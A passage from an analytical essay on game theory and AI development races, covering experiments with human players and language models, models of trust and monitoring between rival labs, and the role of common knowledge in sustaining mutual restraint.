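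Pledges in the experiment were also more reliable when players knew the threshold. With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. The two groups that failed did so because one member of each contributed far less. When the threshold was unknown, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, and when the size of the loss was also unknown, 75% did. Players in these treatments proposed and pledged more than those with a known threshold but contributed about half as much. Their ambitious targets were mainly attempts to get others to contribute.

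About a third of them gave nothing, and slightly more gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. AI developers under a vague agreement might likewise adopt the easy safety measures and skip the ones that slow them down.

### A race between people

In the target games, players choose how much to give up for the group. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to the choice between restraint and racing. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. Each round, both chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

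The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half that in a tie. But a winner that had developed unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser never faced this risk. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment.

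The single round is a Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so an unsafe choice is not always a failure to cooperate. Two players who always choose the unsafe option do slightly better than two who always choose the safe one when the maximum risk is 10%, but far worse when it is 90%.

The players responded to this difference much less than expected from the payoffs. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. The players' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice among gambles before the race, also did not predict how safely they played.

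The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In one of the regressions, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This resembles conditional cooperation, and the paper connects it with repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which many people copy the other player's last move. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, though the evidence for this is weaker.

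The evidence that falling behind provokes unsafe choices, as the paper's title claims, is even weaker than the evidence that unsafe choices do. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player one step behind had odds of choosing unsafe development about a third higher than a player who was level. This result is barely significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses, and being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as causal.

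Unlike in the simpler games, players in the race are also tempted to be unsafe once to gain a lasting lead. If one player is always safe and the other is unsafe once, then safe for the rest of the race, the second player stays half a step ahead and wins the prize with little risk of a setback. So always being safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments once players can use such strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the equilibrium strategy is to start safely and then copy the rival. An AI agreement has the same weakness if a small, early breach brings a lead that later compliance does not reverse.

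In this design, a setback harms only the player who suffers it, whereas the disasters that safety agreements are meant to prevent would also harm the rival. This limits what can be learned from the experiment about such agreements. A player who thinks a competitor is reckless can let it win without any extra loss, an option that the developers in Tan's model do not have.

### The same race between language models

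Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the race with seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with the choices of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

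The human average of 56% combines cautious, aggressive and imitative players, while most of the models' averages come from something closer to a single type. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the people. In contrast, 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two, both of which began with a safe round by both players.

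Some of this uniformity may arise because the models played against copies of themselves. A model that starts safely and then imitates its opponent will stay safe throughout a game against its copy. A person with the same strategy would sometimes meet an aggressive opponent and play aggressively in return.

The AI models also differed in what they responded to. Opus 5 acted unsafely in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, a much larger change than people showed. In statistical models that predict a player's next move, the opponent's previous action carried 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players carried the most weight.

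Changing the description of the company's executive in a model's instructions from the most risk-averse to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, the gambles that people chose before the race barely predicted how they played. A model's instructions might therefore predict its conduct far better than a personality test predicts a person's, though the instructions directed the models' behavior, while the gambles only measured people's attitudes to risk.

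Pham and colleagues also tried races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano, without an assigned personality, made unsafe choices in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With a risk-seeking personality, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suggest that this happened because a player that often chooses unsafe development moves faster and is more likely to be in the lead. The human evidence about position has the same problem, since unsafe choices may affect a player's position as well as result from it. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs also changed with that number, so the test is weak evidence on whether larger agreements are harder to keep.

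It is also uncertain how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the comparison, most of which are newer and more capable.

*GT-HarmBench* gives language models one-off decisions in written scenarios, such as whether a defence minister should accept limits on autonomous weapons. Overall, the 15 models tested chose the action that was best for both sides combined in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. The small difference is surprising, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. Individual models varied much more. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18% of the dilemmas and 85% of the stag hunts, roughly as a self-interested but trusting player would.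 Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% and 70%, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2% and 20%.

### From students to laboratories and states

These experiments involved little money. In the race between people, the total bonus could not exceed £5, and in the climate games a participant risked at most a few tens of euros. With a company or a war at stake, people may be more careful because they could lose it, or more ruthless because they could win it. We cannot tell which from these experiments, nor can we tell what share of laboratory heads or ministers are conditional cooperators, since students and online volunteers have not had to compete for such positions.

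The difference between treatments is more informative than the level of cooperation in any one of them. Barrett and Dannenberg drew all their players from one pool and offered them the same money, yet 18 of 20 groups succeeded when the threshold was known and none did when it was uncertain. A difference that large is unlikely to depend on the players being students. AI laboratories might not respond as strongly, but uncertainty about the threshold would give them the same reason to leave the costly part to others.

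These games are also much shorter than an agreement that is supposed to last for years. Most take an hour or less, though *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* analyses experiments in Spain in 2018 and 2020 that ran a collective-risk game for 28 days, with one round a day. Anonymous players in a short game have little reputation to protect, which probably makes cooperation harder for them than for AI laboratories that deal with each other repeatedly. The players also face no elections, new investors or technical breakthroughs that could change their payoffs halfway through.

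Laboratories and states act through representatives, who may behave differently from the people they act for. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment with 630 students in which groups favoured representatives who pushed others into cooperating on unequal terms. So a government whose citizens are mostly conditional cooperators might still send a hard bargainer to the negotiations.

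Every player in the target and race games learned from the instructions what the others could win or lose. AI laboratories have to guess their rivals' stakes and whether a rival would return a favour.

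## What doubt about a rival's motives does to restraint

An assurance type wants to hold back only if its rival does, so it has to judge how likely that is. Let q be the probability it puts on its rival's restraint. In the running example, restraint pays 4 if the rival restrains and 0 if it races, so it is worth 4q. Racing pays 3 or 2, so it is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. In a single round, the assurance type restrains when

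4q ≥ 2 + q,

which means that q must be at least 2/3. At 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. At 80%, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8.

In a single round, a lead-seeking type races whatever it expects its rival to do, so the chance that a rival holds back is at most the chance that it is an assurance type. Suppose everyone knows that 60% of possible rivals are assurance types. Even if all of them held back, an assurance type would face a 60% chance of restraint from its rival, which is below the 2/3 it needs to hold back itself, so every assurance type races. In 36% of pairs, both developers are assurance types, and they get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get if both held back. Once the share of assurance types reaches 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which they all hold back, but there is still one in which everyone races.

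A developer's fear of being mistaken for a lead-seeker can also keep q too low. If the developer is 90% confident that its rival is an assurance type, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that such a rival trusts it enough to hold back, q is 63%, just under the threshold.

The threshold is high because a developer loses 2 by holding back when its rival races (0 instead of 2), but gains only 1 by holding back when its rival does too (4 instead of 3). In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. By the earlier arithmetic, a developer that put the chance of disaster at 30% instead of 20% would get 1 from racing while its rival held back, and would need only 40% confidence in its rival. A developer that put the chance at 15.5% would get 3.9 and need 95% confidence. But fear of disaster can also raise the threshold. A developer in Tan's Saviour's Trap thinks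 its rival's system is the unsafe one, so holding back while the rival races is worse for it than the 0 in the table.

Repeated play lowers the confidence a developer needs in its rival before restraint is worthwhile. Suppose the rival either follows GRIM or always races, and the discount factor is 1/2. A developer that follows GRIM gets 8 if the rival does too and 2 if the rival always races. A developer that races from the start gets 5 against a rival that follows GRIM and 4 against one that always races. Restraint is therefore the better choice if the developer is more than 40% confident that the rival follows GRIM. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is below 10%. It is this low because a developer that wrongly trusts its rival is at a disadvantage for only one round. If a single round of racing gave the rival a lasting lead, the developer would need much more confidence.

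### The security dilemma and trust

In international relations, the same problem is known as the security dilemma. A state that arms to defend itself makes its neighbours feel less secure, because most weapons can also be used to attack, and the neighbours arm in response. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) recount that the political scientist Robert Jervis modelled this in the 1970s as a stag hunt and blamed the resulting spiral on leaders who failed to understand it. Baliga and Sjöström find this explanation unsatisfying, because rational leaders who both knew they were in a stag hunt should be able to agree not to arm.

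Doubt about the other side's preferences can explain the spiral even if leaders are rational. In a 1997 model, the political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguished "greedy" states, which want war, from "security seekers", which want peace but cannot be sure whom they face. *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, published by E-International Relations, reports that Kydd defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as a belief that it would rather exploit cooperation. In the running example, a developer's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being an assurance type.

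Some agreements can hold without trust. Two lead-seeking types with discount factors above 1/3 can keep an agreement under GRIM even though each knows the other would exploit it if there were no punishment. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister whose views E-International Relations discusses, makes a similar point when he rejects trust and looks for agreements that serve both sides' interests. Each party still needs some confidence that the other cares about later rounds.

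With AI, it is hard to infer a rival's intentions from what the rival builds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of them are often wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. If a laboratory wrongly believes a competitor is ahead and buys chips to keep up, it will look to that competitor as though it is seeking a lead.

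During the cold war, advocates of deterrence held that wars begin when an aggressor meets too little resistance, so the United States should be tough with the Soviet Union. Those who blamed mutual fear recommended reassurance. Baliga and Sjöström assume that fear is the problem and say their model cannot settle this debate. The model's lessons apply to AI developers only if most of them would rather hold back together than lead.

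### How a small chance of hostility spreads

If there are only two types, assurance types are forced to race only when lead-seekers make up more than a third of possible rivals. Baliga and Sjöström show that a far smaller share can be enough if payoffs vary by degrees. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Almost every government would prefer that neither side build, but a few find weapons so cheap or so attractive that they build regardless. Each government knows its own cost of building but only the distribution of the other's.

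The same thing happens in the running example if developers' payoffs from racing alone are spread evenly between 3 and 4.05. The roughly 5% of developers with payoffs above 4 are lead-seekers.

1. The lead-seekers race, so nobody can expect restraint with a probability above 95%.
2. That is too low for developers with payoffs above 3.9. They race as well, which brings the total to 14%.
3. A probability of 86% is too low for those with payoffs above 3.67, and the total reaches 37%.
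4. A probability of 63% is too low even for developers with a payoff of 3, so everyone races.

This is the only equilibrium, although neither developer is a lead-seeker in about 91% of pairs.

Whether the fear spreads to every government depends on how many have low costs of building weapons. Let d be a government's loss from being unarmed while its rival arms, and let F(c) be the share of governments whose cost of building is at most c. Baliga and Sjöström find that everyone arms, however rare the hostile types are, if F(c) × d ≥ c at every cost c. For example, if d is 10, at least 20% of governments must have costs of 2 or less, and at least half must have costs of 5 or less. If the share is too small at some cost, and a government gains little enough by arming alone, some governments can safely refrain. The condition also fails when both sides know each other's payoffs fairly precisely,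 so the fear spreads this way only when uncertainty is wide. AI developers may well be that uncertain about each other's payoffs, since small differences in their estimates of risk change those payoffs so much.

Talk can stop arming from spreading, even though every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström construct an equilibrium in which these claims carry some information. Governments with the highest costs of building weapons, which they call normal, describe themselves as doves. So do the very tough ones, which plan to arm whatever they hear. Only the fairly tough, which mainly want to match their rival, call themselves hawks. When both governments claim to be hawks, neither builds. When one claims to be a hawk and the other a dove, both build. When both claim to be doves, the normal ones refrain.

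Talk can prevent an arms race because the fairly tough types, who would have spread fear from the very tough types to the normal ones, have left the group of doves. If the hostile types are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero. But ignoring everything that is said is also an equilibrium, and a normal type sometimes trusts a false dove. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 signed an accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one and did not intend to keep it. To distinguish itself from such a partner, a developer needs a signal that a rival seeking the lead would not be willing to copy.

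### A rival that may never stop

The parties in these models choose simultaneously. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop. It opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Two assurance types would say these things, but so might a lead-seeker that hoped its rival would pause first.

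Both firms in the model advance at the same fixed speed, and neither can restart after stopping. (In the same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time.) A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, but its rival's further progress reduces those earnings. A disaster may end both firms' profits as long as either is advancing, but not after both have stopped.

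If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and have common knowledge that both are rational, they never race once the hazard reaches the proportional rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it kept advancing while its rival stood still. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. Mutual racing is an equilibrium when two assurance types choose simultaneously, but here one firm can rule it out by visibly stopping first.

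Fudenberg and Koh then relax both assumptions. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and each may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A rational firm that considered the hazard negligible would behave the same way.

The analysis of trust assumes that the danger is already high enough for a rational firm to stop if it knew its rival had stopped. In the numerical example, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a rate of 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rate is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. A firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current profit if both firms stop, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops but its rival never does.

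The paper's formulas give the following values when news takes an average of two units of time to arrive. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational.

| What a rational rival does | What the firm does | Value at 5% trust | Value at 12% trust | Value at 25% trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for news of a stop | Stops now | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Waits for news of a stop | Never stops | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
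| Stops now | Stops now | 1.20 | 1.85 | 3.06 |
| Stops now | Waits for news of a stop | 1.39 | 1.69 | 2.25 |

At 5% trust, neither firm will stop first, because never stopping is worth more (1.18 against 0.87). An arrangement to stop together also fails, because each firm would rather keep racing until it learned that the other had stopped (1.39 against 1.20). With these numbers, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is below 8.7%, even if both firms are in fact rational.

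Between 8.7% and 17.4% trust, the firms can stop together, but neither will stop first. At 12% trust, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now gets 1.85 by stopping and 1.69 by waiting, so it stops. If it expects the rival to wait for news, it gets more by racing. Immediate stopping by rational firms and racing forever are therefore both equilibria, and the firms' expectations of each other determine which occurs.

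When a firm thinks its rival is more than 17.4% likely to be rational, stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival waits for news. Stopping together remains an equilibrium, and two rational firms are less likely to race forever in any equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability of racing forever is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds that the rival is rational. This limit is 40% when the rival is 25% likely to be rational and about 4% when it is 50% likely.

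These thresholds are much lower than the 2/3 in the running example, but they come from the same formula. In a joint stop, a firm that trusts the wrong rival loses only 0.44, while a firm that trusts the right one gains 4.55 over waiting, so 8.7% trust is enough. The loss is small because racing would soon ruin the firm anyway. But a firm that stops at 12% trust has only a 12% chance of avoiding disaster, because a rival that never stops will eventually cause one.

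### When faster detection makes stopping harder

In *Racing to Ruin*, quicker news of a rival's stop may not make stopping easier. It encourages a firm to stop first, since a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also encourages the firm to wait, since less can go wrong before the news arrives.

Suppose trust is about 8%. If news takes 2.5 units of time on average, stopping together is worth 1.51 and waiting for confirmation is worth 1.49, so a joint stop can hold. If news takes one unit, waiting is worth 1.65 and the joint stop breaks down. Nobody goes first either, because going first is worth 1.07 and racing forever is worth 1.18. If news takes half a unit, going first is worth 1.20, so the race need not go on forever. A joint stop can hold when the average delay is above about 2.3 units, and going first is worth more than racing forever when the delay is below about 0.56 units. At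 any delay between the two, nobody stops and disaster is certain.

Early stopping returns, but now one firm stops first and the other follows. Even with instant detection, two rational firms could still race forever, with a probability of up to 30% at this level of trust.

In this example, faster detection does this damage only when trust is between roughly 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection moves the firms directly from a situation where they may stop to one where going first is worthwhile. Below about 5%, no speed of detection helps. Firms that barely trust each other therefore have reason to be careful with a modest improvement in monitoring, while firms that trust each other more can welcome it.

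The results also assume that stopping is permanent, but a laboratory's pause usually is not. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting could lead them to stop earlier, but could also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise stop. They are still working on that case.

### Doubt about a rival's progress

Developers may also know what a rival wants but not how close it is to winning. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In this model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

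In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend this model and find that the effect can go either way. Each of two states has a research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its technology works without disaster if it wins. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus its enmity towards the rival if the rival wins safely, while both states get 0 if there is a disaster.

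If the better performer always wins and capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a state that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe, while one that is 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of disaster. Making capabilities public therefore reduces the danger when one state is far ahead but increases it when the race is close. If each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which neglect safety because they assume they are behind.

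Whether a race is safer on average with public or private capabilities depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. In the example they plot, public capabilities are more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below. At 6, a state that gives up a tenth of the maximum safety to get ahead of an otherwise equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. States that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether reducing safety would help them.

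Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957, Soviet boasts about missile production helped persuade the United States that it was far behind, and it began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly proved that the Soviets were making real progress in a close race, and the Americans hurried their own satellite program. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

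News about motives and news about progress can have opposite effects on restraint. An assurance type becomes more willing to hold back when it learns that its rival is also an assurance type. But if it learns that the rival has made as much progress as it has, and a small lead would decide the race, it may value racing alone so highly that it becomes a lead-seeking type.

It is hard for a developer to show rivals its motives without also revealing what it is building, because nobody can inspect a motive directly and rivals look for evidence of it in the developer's work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal military secrets. An inspector who checks that a laboratory is below an agreed limit will likewise learn something about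 how far below it is.

Keeping progress secret avoids this problem but makes motives harder to judge, because rivals can't tell whether a developer is hiding its progress to avoid provoking a race or to win one. EA Forum's *AI race* warns that if developers come to believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that prevents rivals from building trust.

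## How common knowledge of willingness makes restraint possible

Suppose two assurance types, A and B, have each privately worked out that the other would hold back if it expected the same in return. They may still race, because A can doubt that B knows A is willing, or that B knows that A knows B is willing. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that this problem can persist however many messages they exchange.

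### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who face one of two coordination games, but only one of them learns which. Their computers exchange automatic messages over a line that sometimes fails. In the running example, suppose both developers know that B is an assurance type, but B thinks A is equally likely to be an assurance type or a lead-seeking type. If A is an assurance type, its computer sends B's computer a message saying so. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so about 99 arrive on average. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer received and chooses once between restraint and racing.

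An assurance type needs to be at least 2/3 confident that its rival will hold back. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. If A is a lead-seeking type, it races.
2. If B receives nothing, there is only about a 1% chance that A is an assurance type whose message went missing. B races.
3. If A is an assurance type and hears nothing back, either its message went missing or B's confirmation did. The missing message is slightly more likely (50.3%), because B can only confirm a message that arrives. In that case B races, so A can be at most 49.7% confident of restraint. A races.
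4. If B receives one message and nothing more, either its confirmation went missing or A's next message did. The odds are the same, and if the confirmation went missing, A races. So B races too.
5. The same argument applies after two confirmations, or two hundred.

Both developers therefore race even when each knows that the other is willing, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tells an equivalent story about two hikers who text each other about a storm, and proves that no finite number of delivered messages can guarantee that they will meet.

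The result depends on the payoffs. A developer that needed only 40% confidence, like the one that put the chance of disaster at 30%, would hold back without any confirmation, because 49.7% is enough.

The breakdown of restraint also depends on the exchange having no fixed end. If A's computer sends one message and B's computer is not set up to reply, A is 99% sure that the message arrived, and joint restraint is an equilibrium. Adding confirmations makes restraint harder to sustain, because a missing confirmation gives the sender reason to doubt that its message arrived. Two laboratories that communicate privately may do better to agree in advance which message is the last.

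*Faulty Communication*, a later variation on Rubinstein's game, finds that the same failure occurs with more realistic timing, and also when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A round of bilateral meetings among laboratories would have this weakness.

### What a public event adds

If A announces its willingness at a meeting that B attends, neither has to worry whether the last message arrived. B hears the announcement, A sees B hear it, and B sees that A sees this. *Common Knowledge and Common Belief* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge, 2009) credits David Lewis with the first formal analysis of such situations. In Lewis's account, a fact becomes common knowledge through a state of affairs, such as the meeting, that everyone has reason to believe holds. That state of affairs must also give everyone reason to believe the fact and to believe that everyone else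 is in the same position. People can then work out as many levels of "knows that" as they need.

Everyone can know about an event without it being common knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of residents who each watch an act of vandalism through a gap in their curtains. Every resident knows about it, but none can tell who else does. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies and prominent advertisements work by letting people see that others are watching too. A buyer who sees a prominent advertisement for a new technical standard, for instance, learns that other buyers have heard of it.

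*Contra Common Knowledge*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, for reasons like the possibility that someone at the meeting was looking at a phone. But two developers can coordinate without it. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, describes a weaker condition called common p-belief, in which everyone believes the fact with probability at least p, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. In the running example, a p of 2/3 is enough for joint restraint to be an equilibrium.

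The e-mail game fails even this weaker test, because a developer always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other has seen one message too few. A well-attended public announcement can easily pass it, even if a few people were distracted.

### When knowledge is slightly noisy

Developers may also lack common knowledge because each measures the situation slightly differently. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied this problem in 1993 using models they called global games.

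Suppose the payoff from racing alone is the same for both developers and lies somewhere between 2 and 5. Each estimates it from its own tests, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. If the true payoff is 3, neither developer could think it was above 3.2, so both know that both are assurance types. But this is not common knowledge, because each further level of "one knows that the other knows" widens the range of payoffs that have to be considered, until it includes payoffs above 4, where racing is best whatever the rival does.

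If the payoff is x, an assurance type holds back when its confidence that its rival will hold back is at least 2/(6 − x), which is 2/3 when x is 3. A developer whose estimate is above 4.1 is sure that x is above 4, so it races. A developer with a slightly lower estimate thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is higher than its own, in which case the rival races. It needs far more than even odds of restraint, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to each slightly lower estimate until x reaches 2, where even odds are enough. In the running example x is 3, so both developers race.

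Any errors, however small, are enough to cause this. Carlsson and van Damme showed that with slight noise of this kind, players choose the risk-dominant action, which is the one that has the higher expected payoff against a rival equally likely to choose either action. Against such a rival, restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so racing is the safer action, though only for the developer that chooses it.

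In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear of hostile governments spreads only when each side is very uncertain about the other. Here it can spread with hardly any uncertainty because both developers are estimating the same quantity, so a developer near the threshold for restraint expects its rival to be near it too.

The selection can also favour restraint. If both developers put the chance of disaster at about 30%, x falls to about 1, and each will hold back if it sees even odds that the other will. Slight noise then selects restraint, provided that some possible payoffs would make restraint best whatever the rival did. An agreement could have the same effect by reducing the loss to a party that holds back alone, in the running example from 2 to less than 1.

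Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended global games to many players, most famously to model speculative attacks on currencies. In their models, both outcomes can again be equilibria when public information is precise enough compared with each player's private information. A trusted public report on how dangerous the systems are could therefore make joint restraint possible for two developers who would have raced on the basis of their private tests alone. The report would not guarantee restraint, because joint racing would still be an equilibrium.

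### Motives and expected actions

When two developers have common knowledge that both are assurance types, joint restraint and joint racing both remain equilibria, because each will still race if it expects the other to. Their motives make joint restraint possible, but whether it happens depends on what each expects the other to do. They can address those expectations more directly by jointly announcing that they will stop training above a certain size on 1 March than by jointly announcing that they are worried.

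Even a developer's announcement of what it will do may not convince its rival. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in this kind of game wants the other player to cooperate regardless of what it plans to do itself. An assurance type that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it too would promise restraint. A developer that expects others to believe its promise has no reason to break it, but its rival cannot be sure that the developer expected to be believed.

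Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, tested how such expectations affect choices. In their game, mutual cooperation paid 150 Swedish kronor, cooperating alone paid nothing and defecting always paid 100, so a player again needed to be at least 2/3 confident that the other would cooperate. They used a questionnaire to label 234 students in Stockholm as having high or low trust in people, then told players about different combinations of these labels.

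Players cooperated 58% of the time with partners labelled high-trust and 31% of the time with partners labelled low-trust. When both players knew a player's label, and knew that the other knew it, players labelled high-trust also cooperated more (52% of the time) than those labelled low-trust (31%). In a second experiment, the researchers assigned the labels at random and told the players so, but the labels still strongly predicted what players did. A random label gives no information about a player's character, so it can only help two players form the same expectation. The experiment suggests that a shared expectation is often enough to influence whether people cooperate.

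### Experiments on levels of knowledge

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. They ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs, which was worthwhile only on days when the price was high. Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives these conditions and results:

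| How the baker and butcher learned the price | Bakers who tried to coordinate |
|---|---|
| A messenger told only the baker | About 10% |
| A messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew | Just under half |
| A messenger told both, and the butcher knew that the baker knew, but not that the baker knew this about the butcher | Just under half |
| A loudspeaker announced it to both | About 90% |

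Kyle Thomas, the lead author, gave slightly different rounded figures in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) of 15% for private knowledge, 50% for shared knowledge and 85% for common knowledge. He added that changing the payoffs or the number of players made little difference under private knowledge. If rival laboratories behaved like these participants, an assurance type could expect restraint about half the time under shared knowledge, which is less than the 2/3 it needs. After a public announcement, it could expect restraint well over 2/3 of the time.

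The loudspeaker may have worked without anyone reasoning about what others know. De Freitas and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2014 study, note that a public signal might instead trigger an urge to coordinate. Their own studies tested reasoning about others' knowledge directly. In one, participants watched cartoons of two security guards who saw a student spill coffee, then judged whether one guard would be justified in a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". When the guards had watched the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants said yes, compared with 17.5% when each had watched unseen by the other.

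This supports the idea that people connect public events with common knowledge, though the study had fewer than 60 participants, who judged fictional characters and had nothing at stake. The 17.5% who said yes in the private case also suggest that people sometimes err by assuming that others know what they know.

Bolander and colleagues found this error to be common and expensive. In their "Canteen Dilemma", two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. Both like to meet for coffee, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't rule out that the other will arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't rule out that the other will arrive at 8:50 and face that uncertainty, and so on back to the start of the morning. As in the e-mail game, the only strategy with no risk of a mismatch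 is never to have coffee.

Almost nobody followed the strategy of always going to the office. The 680 people recruited online played in pairs and kept an average of $2.36 of an initial $10 bonus, although two players who always went to the office could have kept $9.80 each. Across the online experiment and two classroom versions, about 90% of players who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When players were asked afterwards for a time at which it would be safe to go to the canteen, fewer than 4% said there was none.

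The e-mail game and global games both assume that people follow a chain of reasoning to its end. Players in the canteen experiment often didn't, which makes the two models a weaker guide to what people do in practice. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80% of the time, but almost half of the pairs that included an 8:50 arrival ended up in different places. Laboratory heads who had exchanged a few private assurances might likewise hold back successfully most of the time, then fail badly in a borderline case that each had thought was safe.

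### Agreement about risk and disagreement about values

A public exchange can reveal what developers believe about risk as well as what they want, and the two kinds of disclosure have different effects. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior and their current estimates of a probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal.

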